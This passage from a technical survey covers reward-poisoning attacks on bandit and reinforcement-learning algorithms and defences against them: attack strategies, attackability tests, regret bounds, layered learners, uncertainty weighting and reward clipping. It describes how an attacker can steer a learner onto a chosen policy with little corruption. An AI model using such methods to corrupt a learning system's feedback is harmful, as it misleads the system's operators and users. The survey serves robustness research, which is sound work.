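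An attacker that cannot force a learner onto one bad policy may still easily force it onto another. Suppose the attacker in the same environment erases only the reward for switching at the second step. Starting from A, switching and then staying now looks best to the learner. That earns 1.6, whereas switching twice earns 2 in clean reward, so the learner loses 0.4 per episode for the rest of the run. The attacker has to corrupt a reward only when the learner switches at the second step, which soon becomes rare. Every false reward is 0, so clipping to [0,1] would leave them unchanged.

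An attacker who can also replace the learner's actions can succeed in the counterexample. When the learner tries to switch, the attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0. The learner never reaches B, and an attempted switch in A followed by staying earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. Rangi and colleagues proved that manipulating both actions and rewards forces any order-optimal learner onto any target policy with total corruption of about √T, even with all rewards in [0,1]. No attack can do this with a lower order of corruption, because an algorithm by Chen and colleagues keeps its regret to about √T + C² and so withstands any total corruption C that grows more slowly than √T.

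### Bandits are cheaper still

In the two-state example, the reward of 0.6 available in B protects the learner from a false reward in A. A bandit lacks this protection because it has no later states. If the attacker's preferred headline has a click rate above zero, the attacker can make it look best by erasing the clicks on all the others.

An attack can also require much less total corruption. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) considers learners whose regret on clean data grows only as log T, which many standard bandit algorithms achieve. The attacker tracks each arm's average clean reward. Whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts from the reward an upper estimate of that arm's lead over the target. If the chosen arm's mean reward is 0.5 and the target's is 0.4, the deduction starts above 0.1 and shrinks towards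 it as the estimates improve. With high probability, the learner chooses the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the total corruption grows as log T. Going from a million rounds to a billion increases log T by half but multiplies √T by about 32.

The attacker must see the learner's choice, but it does not need to use extreme values or know the learner's algorithm. A weak adversary, which cannot see the choice, would have to lower the better arm's reward in every round, and deductions of 0.1 would add up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Liu and Shroff attribute the success of earlier robust bandit algorithms to the fact that those algorithms face only weak adversaries.

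Liu and Shroff prove that their attack works against any bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret, though they conclude more broadly that no good bandit algorithm can withstand it. A learner that keeps trying every arm more often than these algorithms do will lose more reward on clean data, but the attacker must falsify more rewards to keep it on the target arm.

They also tested attacks on a stored batch of rewards, which the attacker edits before the learner's next update. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds, the target was the arm with the lowest mean, and every attack succeeded. The attacker made small edits, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes as a share of the same quantity for the original rewards:

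- below 10% against ε-greedy, which usually chooses the arm with the highest average and sometimes a random one;
- below 2% against UCB, which adds a bonus to the averages of rarely tried arms;
- below 5% against Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm and chooses the highest.

### Testing whether an environment is attackable

Whether an attacker can force a policy with little corruption depends on the environment as well as the algorithm. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an exact test for linear environments, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. They call an environment attackable for a target policy if an attacker can make any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T follow that policy in nearly all episodes, using total corruption that also grows more slowly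 than T.

The test is an optimisation problem over false reward parameters. It maximises the smallest margin by which the target action beats any alternative, across all the states that the target policy visits. The parameters must be limited in size and leave the rewards of target actions in those states unchanged. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest achievable margin is positive. In the counterexample of Rangi and colleagues, that margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

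A bandit with a single feature shows why linear structure can protect a learner. Suppose a headline's mean reward is θ times its feature value, with θ = 0.8. The target headline has a feature value of 0.5 and a mean reward of 0.4, while its rival has values of 1 and 0.8. The attacker wants to leave the target's rewards honest and still have the learner show it nearly always. The learner would estimate θ as 0.8 from those honest rewards and predict 0.8 for the rival, whatever the attacker had reported in the few rounds when the rival appeared. The target's margin over the rival is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the attack cannot succeed with little total corruption.

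To test the prediction on more realistic problems, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that made three simulated control tasks approximately linear. The attacker tried to make a two-legged robot run backwards (Half-Cheetah), a car climb the wrong hill (MountainCar) and a pendulum stay at a right angle instead of upright. The features differed between training runs, so the same task could come out as attackable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

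| Task | Predicted attackable: learner adopted the target behaviour | Predicted robust: attack failed to produce the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

Versions wrongly classified as robust matter more to a defender. The attack succeeded against between 7% and 12% of the versions that the test classified as robust. The classification also applies only to the learned features, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge, and may not hold for the original task. A designer could use the test to find targets that are easy to attack, but a negative margin for one target and one set of features is weak grounds for leaving a learner undefended.

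An attacker who knows the environment can find its strategy by solving the optimisation problem. An attacker who has to learn the environment first must corrupt the rewards more, and the proof for that case relies on several further conditions, including a particular type of learner.

| Learner and source | What the attacker alters | How the total cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with log T regret (Liu and Shroff) | Rewards, to any value | log T |
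| Episodic, √T regret (Rangi and colleagues) | Rewards, to any value | About √T |
| Episodic, √T regret (Rangi and colleagues) | Rewards, within [0,1] | Some targets impossible if target actions' rewards are off limits |
| Episodic, √T regret (Rangi and colleagues) | Rewards within [0,1], and actions | About √T |
| Linear, positive margin, known to the attacker (Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues) | Rewards | More slowly than T |
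| Linear, unknown to the attacker (Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues) | Rewards | About T^(3/4), under further conditions |

### A loss that no defence can rule out

These attacks all exploit standard algorithms. A better algorithm might resist them, but some loss is unavoidable if the adversary can corrupt a fixed fraction ε of the episodes. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the learner returns a policy worse than the best one by ε/(2(1 − γ)).

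The proof uses two environments that differ in one probability. In both, the learner makes a single choice, then moves to either a good state or a bad state and stays there forever. The reward at every step is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Action 2 leads to the good state with probability 1/2 in both environments. Action 1 does so with probability (1 − ε)/2 in the first environment and (1 + ε)/2 in the second. For ε = 0.01, these probabilities are 0.495 and 0.505. Action 2 is therefore better in the first environment, and action 1 is better in the second. The good state's discounted return, measured from arrival, is 1/(1 − γ), so the wrong choice lowers the expected return by ε/2 times that amount.

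The adversary wants to make the first environment look like the second. Suppose a single number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides the outcome of action 1 in both environments. The learner reaches the good state if U is at most 0.495 in the first environment, or at most 0.505 in the second. The outcomes differ only when U falls between these thresholds, which happens 1% of the time. In those episodes, the adversary reports the good state instead of the bad one. The learner's observations then have exactly the same distribution as in the second environment.

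The adversary must also stay within its limit of 100 alterations. If the learner tries action 1 in all 10,000 episodes, the adversary needs 100 alterations on average. The actual number varies, but it stays within the limit with probability at least about one half. If the learner tries action 1 less often, the adversary needs fewer alterations.

When the adversary succeeds, the learner sees the same kind of data in both environments, so it cannot tell them apart. Whatever rule it uses, it makes the wrong choice with probability at least 1/2 in one of them. Zhang and colleagues assume in the learner's favour that it always chooses correctly when the adversary runs out of alterations. Multiplying the adversary's 1/2 chance of success by the learner's 1/2 chance of error gives the probability of 1/4.

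For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.01/(2 × 0.01) = 0.5, on a scale where the best possible value is 100. A learner can hedge by returning a policy that picks each action half the time, which loses 0.25 in both environments. This halves the worst loss, but more episodes do not reduce it further.

The adversary in this proof falsifies the next state, and one false transition can misrepresent all the rewards that follow, which is why the loss contains the factor 1/(1 − γ). The same argument works with false rewards alone if each episode consists of one recommendation and one possible click. Suppose one headline has a click rate of 0.5 and the other has a rate of either 0.495 or 0.505. An adversary who can falsify 1% of the clicks can prevent the learner from telling which rate is true, and the wrong choice loses 0.005 clicks per visitor. Clipping cannot reduce this loss because all the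 rewards, true and false, are 0 or 1.

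## Defending against a limited total of corruption

If an adversary can corrupt only a limited amount over the whole run, the harm to any average shrinks as the learner collects more data. A designer who knows the limit can include the possible harm in the learner's error margins. Otherwise, the learner must determine how much corruption to allow for during the run. It then performs worse than it would with a known limit, and a strong adversary can make this adjustment impossible.

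### Widening the error margin

UCBVI extends UCB, the bandit method that adds a bonus to the averages of rarely tried arms, to problems with many states. The bonus is meant to be at least as large as the likely error in the estimate, so that a potentially good action keeps a high score until there is enough data to rule it out. False rewards can make the error larger than the bonus, so the learner may abandon the best action.

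For a known limit, Lykouris and colleagues enlarge the bonus. Let c be the assumed limit on the number of corrupted episodes, and N the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s. The bonus is

b(s,a) = min{H, 2H√(2L/N) + cH²/N}

L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the problem, the length of the run and the required confidence. The term containing L accounts for ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√N.

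The term cH²/N covers corruption. A corrupted episode has H steps, so it adds at most H false observations of this state–action pair. Each observation consists of a reward and a next state, with a combined value between 0 and H, so a false one changes the sum used to compute the average by at most H. The c corrupted episodes can therefore change the sum by at most cH² and the average by at most cH²/N. The bonus never needs to exceed H, because no policy can earn more than H in an episode.

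Suppose an adversary can falsify c = 100 clicks on the front page, where headline A has a click rate of 0.5 and headline B a rate of 0.4. With H = 1, the corruption term is 100/N. Leaving sampling error aside, a headline's score is its recorded average plus this term. A's score never falls below 0.5. B's recorded average is at most 0.4 + 100/N, so its score is at most 0.4 + 200/N. After 2,000 displays of B, that score is down to 0.5 and the learner stops showing it, having lost 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 clicks. If B's rate were 0.49, the learner might show it 20,000 times, but it would lose only 0.01 clicks per display, so the total loss would again be 200, or 2c.

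With S states and A actions, the regret is at most a power of H times

√(SAT) + S²A ln T + cSA ln T

up to constants and logarithms. The last term comes from adding up c/N over successive visits to one pair, which gives about c ln N, and then over all SA pairs.

No method can avoid a loss of order C, even if the designer knows C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, prove this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards on heads, which uses C units of corruption on average. Both arms then appear to give 1 half the time, so the learner cannot tell from those rounds which is better. Averaged over the two possibilities for which arm is better, the learner chooses the worse arm in half of those rounds and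 loses C.

The widened bonus protects the learner only if the total corruption C is at most the designer's guess c. The designer therefore has to guess high, and a higher guess means more exploration. One compromise is to set c to √(T/(SA)), the largest value that keeps the regret at about √(SAT). With 50 state–action pairs and a million episodes, c is 141 episodes. The learner still does the extra exploration even if every reward is clean.

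### Several learners with different tolerances

If C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T versions of the learner in parallel. Version ℓ keeps the data from roughly one episode in 2^ℓ, selected at random. Version 7, for example, keeps about one episode in 128, so if the adversary corrupts 100 episodes, that version keeps fewer than one of them on average. A small addition to the version's bonus is enough to account for this corruption.

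Version 7 also learns slowly because it receives so little data. The faster versions learn from more episodes, but corrupted rewards may mislead them. To limit this, before each episode every version gives the next faster one a list of the actions it has not ruled out, and the faster version must choose from that list.

With more than one state, a misled version might spend its time in states that the slower versions never visit, so the slower versions would have no data to correct it. Control therefore sometimes passes at random from a faster version to a slower one mid-episode, and the slower version continues from whatever state the faster one has reached.

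With this design, regret grows as C√T, plus a term in C². Suppose version 7 needs 1,000 episodes of its own to rule out a poor action. By then about 128,000 episodes have passed, and the faster versions may have chosen that action in most of them. C multiplies the regret because this delay is proportional to the tolerance.

Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the layers do no better than a single learner with c set to √(T/(SA)). The layers help on easier problems, where the best action is clearly better than the rest and the adversary corrupts few episodes. On these problems, the layered learner's regret grows only with powers of log T.

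### Making corruption add to regret instead of multiplying it

For bandits, Gupta and colleagues removed the multiplication with a method called BARBAR. It divides the run into epochs, each typically about four times as long as the one before. In each epoch, it tries each arm a number of times proportional to 1/Δ̂², where Δ̂ is how far the arm appeared to trail the best one in the previous epoch. An arm that appeared to be 0.1 behind gets 25 times as many tries as one that appeared to be 0.5 behind.

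BARBAR never drops an arm, and its estimates in each epoch use only that epoch's data. An arm that looked bad because of false rewards therefore gets new trials later. The learner draws its arms at random, so a weak adversary cannot concentrate its corruption on the few rounds when a particular arm is drawn. With K arms, the regret is about KC plus the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, where Δ is an arm's true shortfall. The learner does not need to know C.

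The factor K reflects a real weakness in BARBAR. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. If the adversary sets the good arm's rewards to 0 throughout one epoch of about C rounds, all ten arms look equal. BARBAR then tries each arm about equally often in the next epoch, which becomes about ten times longer than it would have been. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) introduces a successor, BARBAT, which prevents this by fixing the length of each epoch in advance and giving the spare rounds to the arm that looked best.

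Chen and colleagues extended BARBAR to problems with many states by treating each policy as an arm. Against a weak adversary, the method's regret is about √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ), where Cʳ and Cᵖ are the total corruption of rewards and transitions. If only rewards are corrupted, this is √T + Cʳ. If transitions are corrupted too, the corruption term is quadratic. The method is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially. With two actions, 20 states and three steps, there are 2⁶⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁸.

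### Testing guesses about C

In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) proved an additive bound that also covers false transitions, without enumerating policies. Their method runs several copies of a learner that requires C as an input, such as UCBVI with the widened bonus, each with a different guess of C.

With T = 1,000,000 episodes, the guesses for C might start near √T = 1,000 and double each time. The copy with the lowest guess controls about half of the episodes, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The copy with a guess of 4,000 controls an eighth of the episodes, so if the true C is 3,000, it is exposed to about 375 units of corruption. It needs a tolerance of only about 500, which keeps the regret from its exploration low.

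The method then compares the copies' rewards per episode. If a copy with a low guess earns less than one with a higher guess, and the gap is larger than chance and their allowed regrets can explain, the low guess must be wrong. The method drops that copy and restarts with the next guess as the lowest. The total regret is about √T + C, apart from factors that depend on the size of the problem.

If the best policy beats every other by at least Δ, a more elaborate version improves the bound from √T + C to min{1/Δ, √T} + C. With T = 1,000,000 and Δ = 0.01, the first term falls from 1,000 to 100. A copy whose guess is high enough soon uses the best policy most of the time, which gives the method a candidate. The method then compares the candidate with a learner that may use any other policy. If the candidate stays ahead, the method plays it more and more. Otherwise, the method doubles the lowest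 guess and starts again. The proof requires a unique best policy and a fixed starting state. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero and the bound returns to √T + C.

Some published bounds appear to be lower than the loss of order C that the coin-tossing adversary forces. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound of about U + √(UC), where U is proportional to the inverse of the smallest gap between actions. This is below order C when C is large, so both results can be true only if they measure regret differently. Wei and colleagues note that an earlier bound of the same form did use another definition. If regret is calculated from the corrupted rewards, the coin-tossing adversary does no harm, because both arms then give the same average reward.

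Adapting to an unknown C can also increase regret on clean data. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment with 80,000 rounds and up to 4,000 units of corruption. At the highest level of corruption, regret as a share of the best achievable reward rose by 1.3 percentage points with an adaptive method and by 2.6 with an ordinary one. But without corruption, the adaptive method had noticeably higher regret than the ordinary one, so a site that expects few false rewards might still prefer the ordinary method.

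### Weighting observations by uncertainty

In a linear model, the mean reward of an action is a weighted sum of its d features, and the learner estimates the weights by least squares. The reward observed for one action therefore affects the estimates for all the others, so a false reward for one action distorts those estimates too.

A wider margin is not enough here, as Wei and colleagues show with a single-feature example. The mean reward is θ times the feature value, and the true θ is 1. For the first 100 rounds, the learner chooses between feature values of 1 and −1, and the adversary reverses the sign of every reward, so θ appears to be −1. After that, all rewards are clean, but the learner chooses between feature values of 0.01 and −0.01.

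Least squares weights each observation by the square of its feature value. The 100 false observations have a combined weight of 100, and each clean one has a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate of θ stays negative for another million rounds. In each of those rounds, the learner picks −0.01 over 0.01 and loses 0.02, for a total loss of 20,000. This loss is of order √(CT). The false rewards contain only 200 units of corruption in total, so √T + C would be 1,200. A wider margin would not change the learner's choice, because it raises the scores of both actions equally.

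The method in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* gives less weight to observations of unfamiliar actions. Let u measure how uncertain the learner is about the chosen action's mean reward, given the data so far. The weight of the observation is

w = min{1, α/u}

Corrupting a reward by some amount shifts the estimate by at most that amount times wu, measured in the units of the error margin. Since wu is never more than α, a total corruption of C adds at most αC to the margin. Setting α to about √d/C limits this addition to about √d, which is no more than ordinary noise adds.

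In the one-feature example, if the noise scale and the limit on θ are both 1, the paper's settings give α = 0.01. The 100 false observations then receive weights between 0.01 and 0.015, which add up to about 1.25 instead of 100. The later, clean observations keep their full weight, because actions with such small feature values involve little uncertainty. The clean observations outweigh the false ones after 12,500 rounds instead of a million, and the loss up to that point is 250 instead of 20,000.

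The regret is about d√T + dC, and the bound holds against a strong adversary. The dC term arises because the learner makes less use of its data on unfamiliar actions and so explores them for longer. The proof limits only the total corruption, so an adversary may put all of it into one reward. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes this bound as optimal and studies the same kind of corruption with noise more prone to extreme values.

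### What a strong adversary can force

The factor d in dC is unavoidable against a strong adversary. Di and Gu cite a proof that uses d unrelated actions. For example, suppose one of ten headlines gets a click from every visitor and the other nine get none. The adversary erases the click the first 100 times the site shows the good headline.

The learner sees only zeros until it has shown the good headline more than 100 times, so it cannot tell which headline is good and has to try them all. If the good headline is equally likely to be any of the ten, the learner will on average show worthless ones at least 450 times before the adversary's budget runs out. With d headlines, the average loss is at least (d − 1)C/2. A weak adversary could not do this, because it would have to erase the good headline's click in every round, whatever the learner showed, and would run out of budget after 100 rounds.

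In the settings covered so far, each action's mean clean reward stayed fixed or depended only on fixed weights. In October 2026, Di and Gu solved a harder version in which an adversary also chooses new clean rewards in every round. Learners for that setting usually divide each reward by the probability of choosing the action. This magnifies false rewards for rarely chosen actions, which a strong adversary can target.

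Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, avoids the division. It assigns each action a number, called a radius, that controls how far one observation can move the reward estimates. The radii never decrease during the run. The learner also adds a bonus based on them, which offsets both the bias from corruption and the ordinary estimation error. For K actions, the regret is about

√(dT log K) + dC

The second term matches the lower bound of order dC, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC. With d = 10, K = 100 and a million rounds, the first term falls from about 31,600 to 6,800. The learner must know C, and each alteration must either be at most 1 or have its effect limited by clipping. For a continuous range of actions, the method needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, so Di and Gu leave open whether a practical algorithm can achieve the same rate.

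A strong adversary also limits what a learner can do when C is unknown. Suppose a learner has a regret of only 1,000 on clean data over a million rounds, with click rates of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. It therefore shows B about 10,000 times. Now suppose B's true rate is 0.6, and the adversary erases a third of its clicks. The learner receives the same data as in the first case, so it again shows B about 10,000 times. The adversary uses about 2,000 units of corruption, and the learner loses 0.1 clicks in each of the other 990,000 rounds, or about 99,000 clicks in total.

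*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* shows generally that if a learner's regret on clean data is at most R, a strong adversary with a budget of order R/d can make the learner's regret grow linearly with T. For the best possible R, about d√T, that budget is about √T, which is 1,000 when T is a million rounds. A designer who expects more corruption has to accept more regret on clean data.

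The conflict also arises in pricing. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) considers a seller who sets a price for each customer without knowing C. No method can keep the seller's regret to order C + log T with probability at least 1 − 1/T. In the hard case, only prices that lose money on clean data could reveal the corruption, so a seller who does well on clean data cannot try them often enough.

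### The bounds compared

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and, for problems with many states, the factors that depend on S, A and H.

| Method | Regret | Must C be known? | Adversary | Size of one corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened bonus (Lykouris and colleagues) | √T + c | Yes, an upper limit c | Weak | Rewards stay in [0,1] |
| Layered learners (Lykouris and colleagues) | (1 + C)√T + C² | No | Weak | Rewards stay in [0,1] |
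| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Sum of 1/Δ, plus KC | No | Weak | Rewards stay in [0,1] |
| Policies as arms, false rewards only (Chen and colleagues) | √T + C | No | Weak | Rewards in an episode total at most H |
| Policy elimination (Chen and colleagues) | √T + C² | No | Strong | Rewards in an episode total at most H |
| Model selection (Wei and colleagues) | min{1/Δ, √T} + C | No | Weak | Bounded, if necessary by clipping |
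| Uncertainty weighting, linear bandits | d√T + dC | Yes | Strong | Only the sum is limited |
| CRW-FTRL, linear bandits (Di and Gu) | √(dT log K) + dC | Yes | Strong | At most 1, if necessary by clipping |

### When the adversary corrupts a constant fraction

Suppose bots supply 1% of a million one-step episodes, so H = 1 and C = 10,000. If the learner has taken an action 10,000 times in one state, the corruption term in its bonus for that action is 10,000/10,000 = 1. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so the learner still treats any value in that range as possible.

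More data does not shrink the corruption term if the adversary corrupts a fixed fraction ε of the episodes. For a pair that accounts for a fraction p of the T episodes, the term is εT/(pT) = ε/p, which does not depend on T. With ε = 0.01, a pair that accounts for half of all episodes has a margin of 0.02, and a pair that accounts for 1% or less has the maximum margin of 1.

The margin is this wide because the adversary might use its whole budget on this pair and falsify every observation of it. If the bots are spread evenly, only about 100 of the 10,000 observations are false and the average is wrong by at most about 0.01. A learner that knows only the limit on the total cannot tell which case it is in. Gupta and colleagues show that, in a bandit where each round is corrupted at random with probability ε, the regret is about εT plus the usual sum of 1/Δ, without the factor K.

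The form of a regret bound determines whether it becomes vacuous when a constant fraction of rewards is corrupted. In this example, a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 can lose at most a million.

| Form of the bound, T = 1,000,000 | C = 500 (0.05%) | C = 10,000 (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 751,000 | 110 million |
| √T + C² | 251,000 | 100 million |
| √T + C | 1,500 | 11,000 |

At 1% corruption, the first two bounds exceed the largest possible loss. The third bound is a regret of 11,000, or about 0.011 per episode, which is roughly one lost click per hundred visitors. That regret grows linearly with T, but many sites could tolerate it, and the coin-tossing adversary shows that no method can do much better in the worst case.

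The factors these formulas leave out can still make an additive bound useless. For the widened bonus, the full corruption term is cSA ln T. With 50 state–action pairs, this is 10,000 × 50 × 13.8, or 6.9 million, and it falls below a million only if the adversary corrupts less than about 0.14% of episodes. For uncertainty weighting, the loss per episode is of order dε, which is 0.1 with ten features and 1 with a hundred. With 50 state–action pairs or a hundred features, then, the theorems guarantee nothing, though a learner may do much better in practice than these upper limits.

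All these figures also depend on each false reward being limited in size. With H = 1, the widened bonus allows for each corrupted episode changing the sum of an action's rewards by 1. A single reward of −10,000 would change that sum by about 10,000, as much as the bonus allows for all the bots together.

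## When clipping rewards is enough and when it fails

Most defences against a limited total amount of corruption need a limit on the size of each false reward. Clipping can supply that limit, and it works well when clean rewards lie in a known range. Maity and Mitra (2024) considered handling unbounded corruption by ignoring every reward above a known bound, but rejected this because clean rewards may have no bound. That objection is sound when clean rewards are unbounded, but the paper's main theorem assumes that they lie in a known range.

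### Clean rewards with a known range

If all clean rewards lie in a known range, clipping to that range leaves them unchanged and brings every false reward into the range. Clipping never moves a false reward further from the clean reward it replaced. The corruption is then bounded, so methods designed for bounded corruption apply.

In their 2026 paper, Maity and Mitra proved how accurate the resulting average is. If clean rewards lie between a and b, and each of M rewards is false with probability ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the clipped mean is at most a constant times

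(b − a)(ε + √(log(8/δ)/M))

The proof bounds the error from false and clean rewards separately. After clipping, a false reward is at most b − a from the true mean, and with high probability at most 1.5εM + 16 log(8/δ) of the M rewards are false. The clean rewards contribute only ordinary sampling error. With 100,000 rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the false rewards add at most 0.016 to the error and sampling adds at most 0.007.

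The trimmed mean does not require a known range. Its corresponding bound is a constant times σ(√ε + √(log(8/δ)/M)). With ε = 0.01, the corruption term is of order 0.1σ, compared with 0.01 times the range for clipping.

This also corrects Maity and Mitra's conjecture in the 2024 paper that an error of order r̄√ε is unavoidable when clean rewards lie between −r̄ and r̄. They used a trimmed mean and obtained an error in the learned values of order r̄√ε/(1 − γ). But with r̄ = 1 and ε = 0.01, false rewards can move the average of the clipped rewards by at most 2r̄ε = 0.02, while r̄√ε is 0.1. The general lower bound behind the conjecture relies on rare clean rewards of about σ/√ε, which a known range of [−1,1] rules out.

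Clipping to the known range is a poor choice if that range is very wide. Suppose a sale can bring in 0 to 1,000 dollars, but the standard deviation is 10 dollars. False entries in 1% of the records can move the clipped mean by 10 dollars, while the trimmed mean's error is of order 1 dollar. Ignoring constant factors, clipping is better when the range is narrower than σ/√ε, which is 100 dollars here.

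A learner that already knows the range loses little by using a trimmed mean instead of clipping. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, studied a bandit algorithm that uses a trimmed mean. For rewards bounded by b, the part of its error that does not shrink with more data is at most 4αb/(1 − 2α), where α is the fraction trimmed. With α = 0.01 and b = 1, this bound is about 0.041. That is several times the 0.01 that clipping can achieve, but it is also roughly proportional to the corrupted fraction.

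A known range also helps with false next states. In the 2026 method, the learner averages its table's values for the next states it observes. A false next state can only make the learner use a different table entry, and the method keeps all entries within a known range, so the error in this average is proportional to ε. But the range grows as 1/(1 − γ), so the final error from false states is of order ε/(1 − γ)², while false rewards contribute √ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the factor is 100 for false states and 10 for false rewards.

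The same reasoning applies when the total corruption is limited. Di and Gu note that clipping changes their regret bound only by a constant factor. In their setting, clipping limits the effect of each false reward to 4, so if an adversary alters 100 rewards by any amount, the designer can run the algorithm with a total corruption of C = 400.

Clipping can give a better guarantee than a more sophisticated defence. Zhang and colleagues studied natural policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. If false rewards must lie in [0,1], the unmodified method finds a policy with an optimality gap of order √ε. For unbounded false rewards, they add a filter and prove a gap of order ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.01, these are 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring other factors that also favour the bounded case. A designer who knows that clean rewards lie in [0,1] can clip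 all rewards to that range and use the first guarantee.

### Choosing a clip without a known range

Suppose clean rewards have mean μ and variance σ² but no known range. Clipping all rewards to the interval [μ − B, μ + B] causes two kinds of error.

Clipping shortens the tails of the clean distribution. If a clean reward is at a distance x > B from μ, clipping moves it by x − B, and x − B < x < x²/B. The average of x² is σ², so clipping shifts the clean mean by at most σ²/B.

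Clipping also lets some corruption through. A false reward ends up at most B from μ, so a fraction ε of false rewards shifts the average by at most εB. Together,

error ≤ σ²/B + εB

A larger B reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at B = σ/√ε, where it is 2σ√ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the best B is 10.

| Clipping distance B | Limit on error from cut tails | Limit on error from false rewards | Total |
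|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

A slightly more careful argument halves the total. The removed part x − B is at most x²/(4B), because (x − 2B)² cannot be negative. The best distance is then σ/(2√ε), or 5 in the example, and the error is at most σ√ε, or 0.1.

Sampling error adds to this, but it shrinks with more data. With B = σ/√ε, the variance of a clipped reward is at most about 2σ², so with 10,000 rewards and σ = 1, the standard error is at most about 0.014.

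The calculation assumes Huber contamination. Under strong contamination, the adversary can also erase the most extreme clean rewards on one side. Erasing a fraction ε of the clean rewards shifts their mean by at most another σ√ε, so the total is still of order σ√ε. The trimmed mean has the same rate, and no estimator can improve on it when the designer knows only the variance.

*On Private and Robust Bandits* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version for bandits that must also keep individual rewards private. It assumes that the average of |X|ᵏ is at most 1 for a clean reward X and some k of at least 2. The learner replaces any reward larger than B in absolute value with 0. The error from removing large clean rewards is then of order 1/Bᵏ⁻¹, and the error from corruption is of order εB. A B of order ε^(−1/k) minimizes the order of the total error, which is then ε^(1 −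 1/k).

For ε = 0.01, this rate is 0.1 when k = 2 and 0.03 when k = 4. As k grows, extreme clean rewards become rarer and the rate approaches 0.01, the same as for a known range. Wu and colleagues also proved that the regret per round cannot be of smaller order than ε^(1 − 1/k). For bandits with a single average per arm, a good cut-off therefore achieves the best possible dependence on ε.

### What the designer has to know

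The best clip depends on ε, σ and μ, and errors in some of these do more harm than errors in others. Suppose the designer sets B = 10 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, but the adversary corrupts 5% of the rewards. The error limit becomes 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, while the best clip for 5% would give 0.45. If instead ε is still 0.01 but the true standard deviation is 3, the limit is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, against 0.6 for the best clip. Centring the clip on the wrong value can do much more harm than either of these errors.

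Suppose an action's rewards have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, and the designer clips them to [−10,10]. Nearly every clean reward becomes 10, so the estimated mean is about 90 too low. A second action with a mean of 50 also gets an estimate of 10. Clipping has erased the difference of 50 between the two actions, so an adversary can make the worse one look better without using extreme values. Changing 1% of the first action's rewards to −10 lowers its average to 9.8, which is below the second action's 10.

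Widening the clip to [−110,110] leaves almost all clean rewards unchanged, but a false reward of −110 is 210 below the mean. Corrupting 1% of the rewards can then lower the average by 2.1, compared with 0.1 when rewards are clipped to within 10 of the true mean.

Wu and colleagues solve this problem by first estimating the centre. They assume only that the mean lies between −D and D, where D can be large. The learner divides this interval into bins, counts how many rewards from the first half of the data fall into each, and takes the fullest bin as a rough centre. It then discards rewards from the second half that are too far from that centre.

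With k = 2 and 1% corruption, the bins are about two standard deviations wide. Even if all the false rewards fall into one bin, they make up only about 1% of the data, while a bin near the true mean contains far more. The guarantee holds for up to about 13% corruption. The number of rewards needed for an accurate estimate grows only logarithmically with D.

If the learner sets its limits from the data, the method is a form of robust estimation rather than clipping in the strict sense. The trimmed mean also gets its limits from the data, so it needs no prior value for the centre or for σ. But the complete Q-learning methods of Maity and Mitra still use upper bounds on the means and variances, because they clip the trimmed mean as a second safeguard.

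That second clip is needed because the trimmed mean's guarantee holds only with high probability and only once there is enough data. Without the clip, an occasional bad estimate could put an arbitrarily large number into the table. The 2024 version uses a fixed limit until the guarantee applies, which takes 37 iterations with 50 state–action pairs, 10,000 iterations in total and a 5% allowed chance of failure. The clip acts on the estimate, not on single rewards, and its range contains the true mean, so it cannot increase the error.

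### A wide clip can still reverse a close comparison

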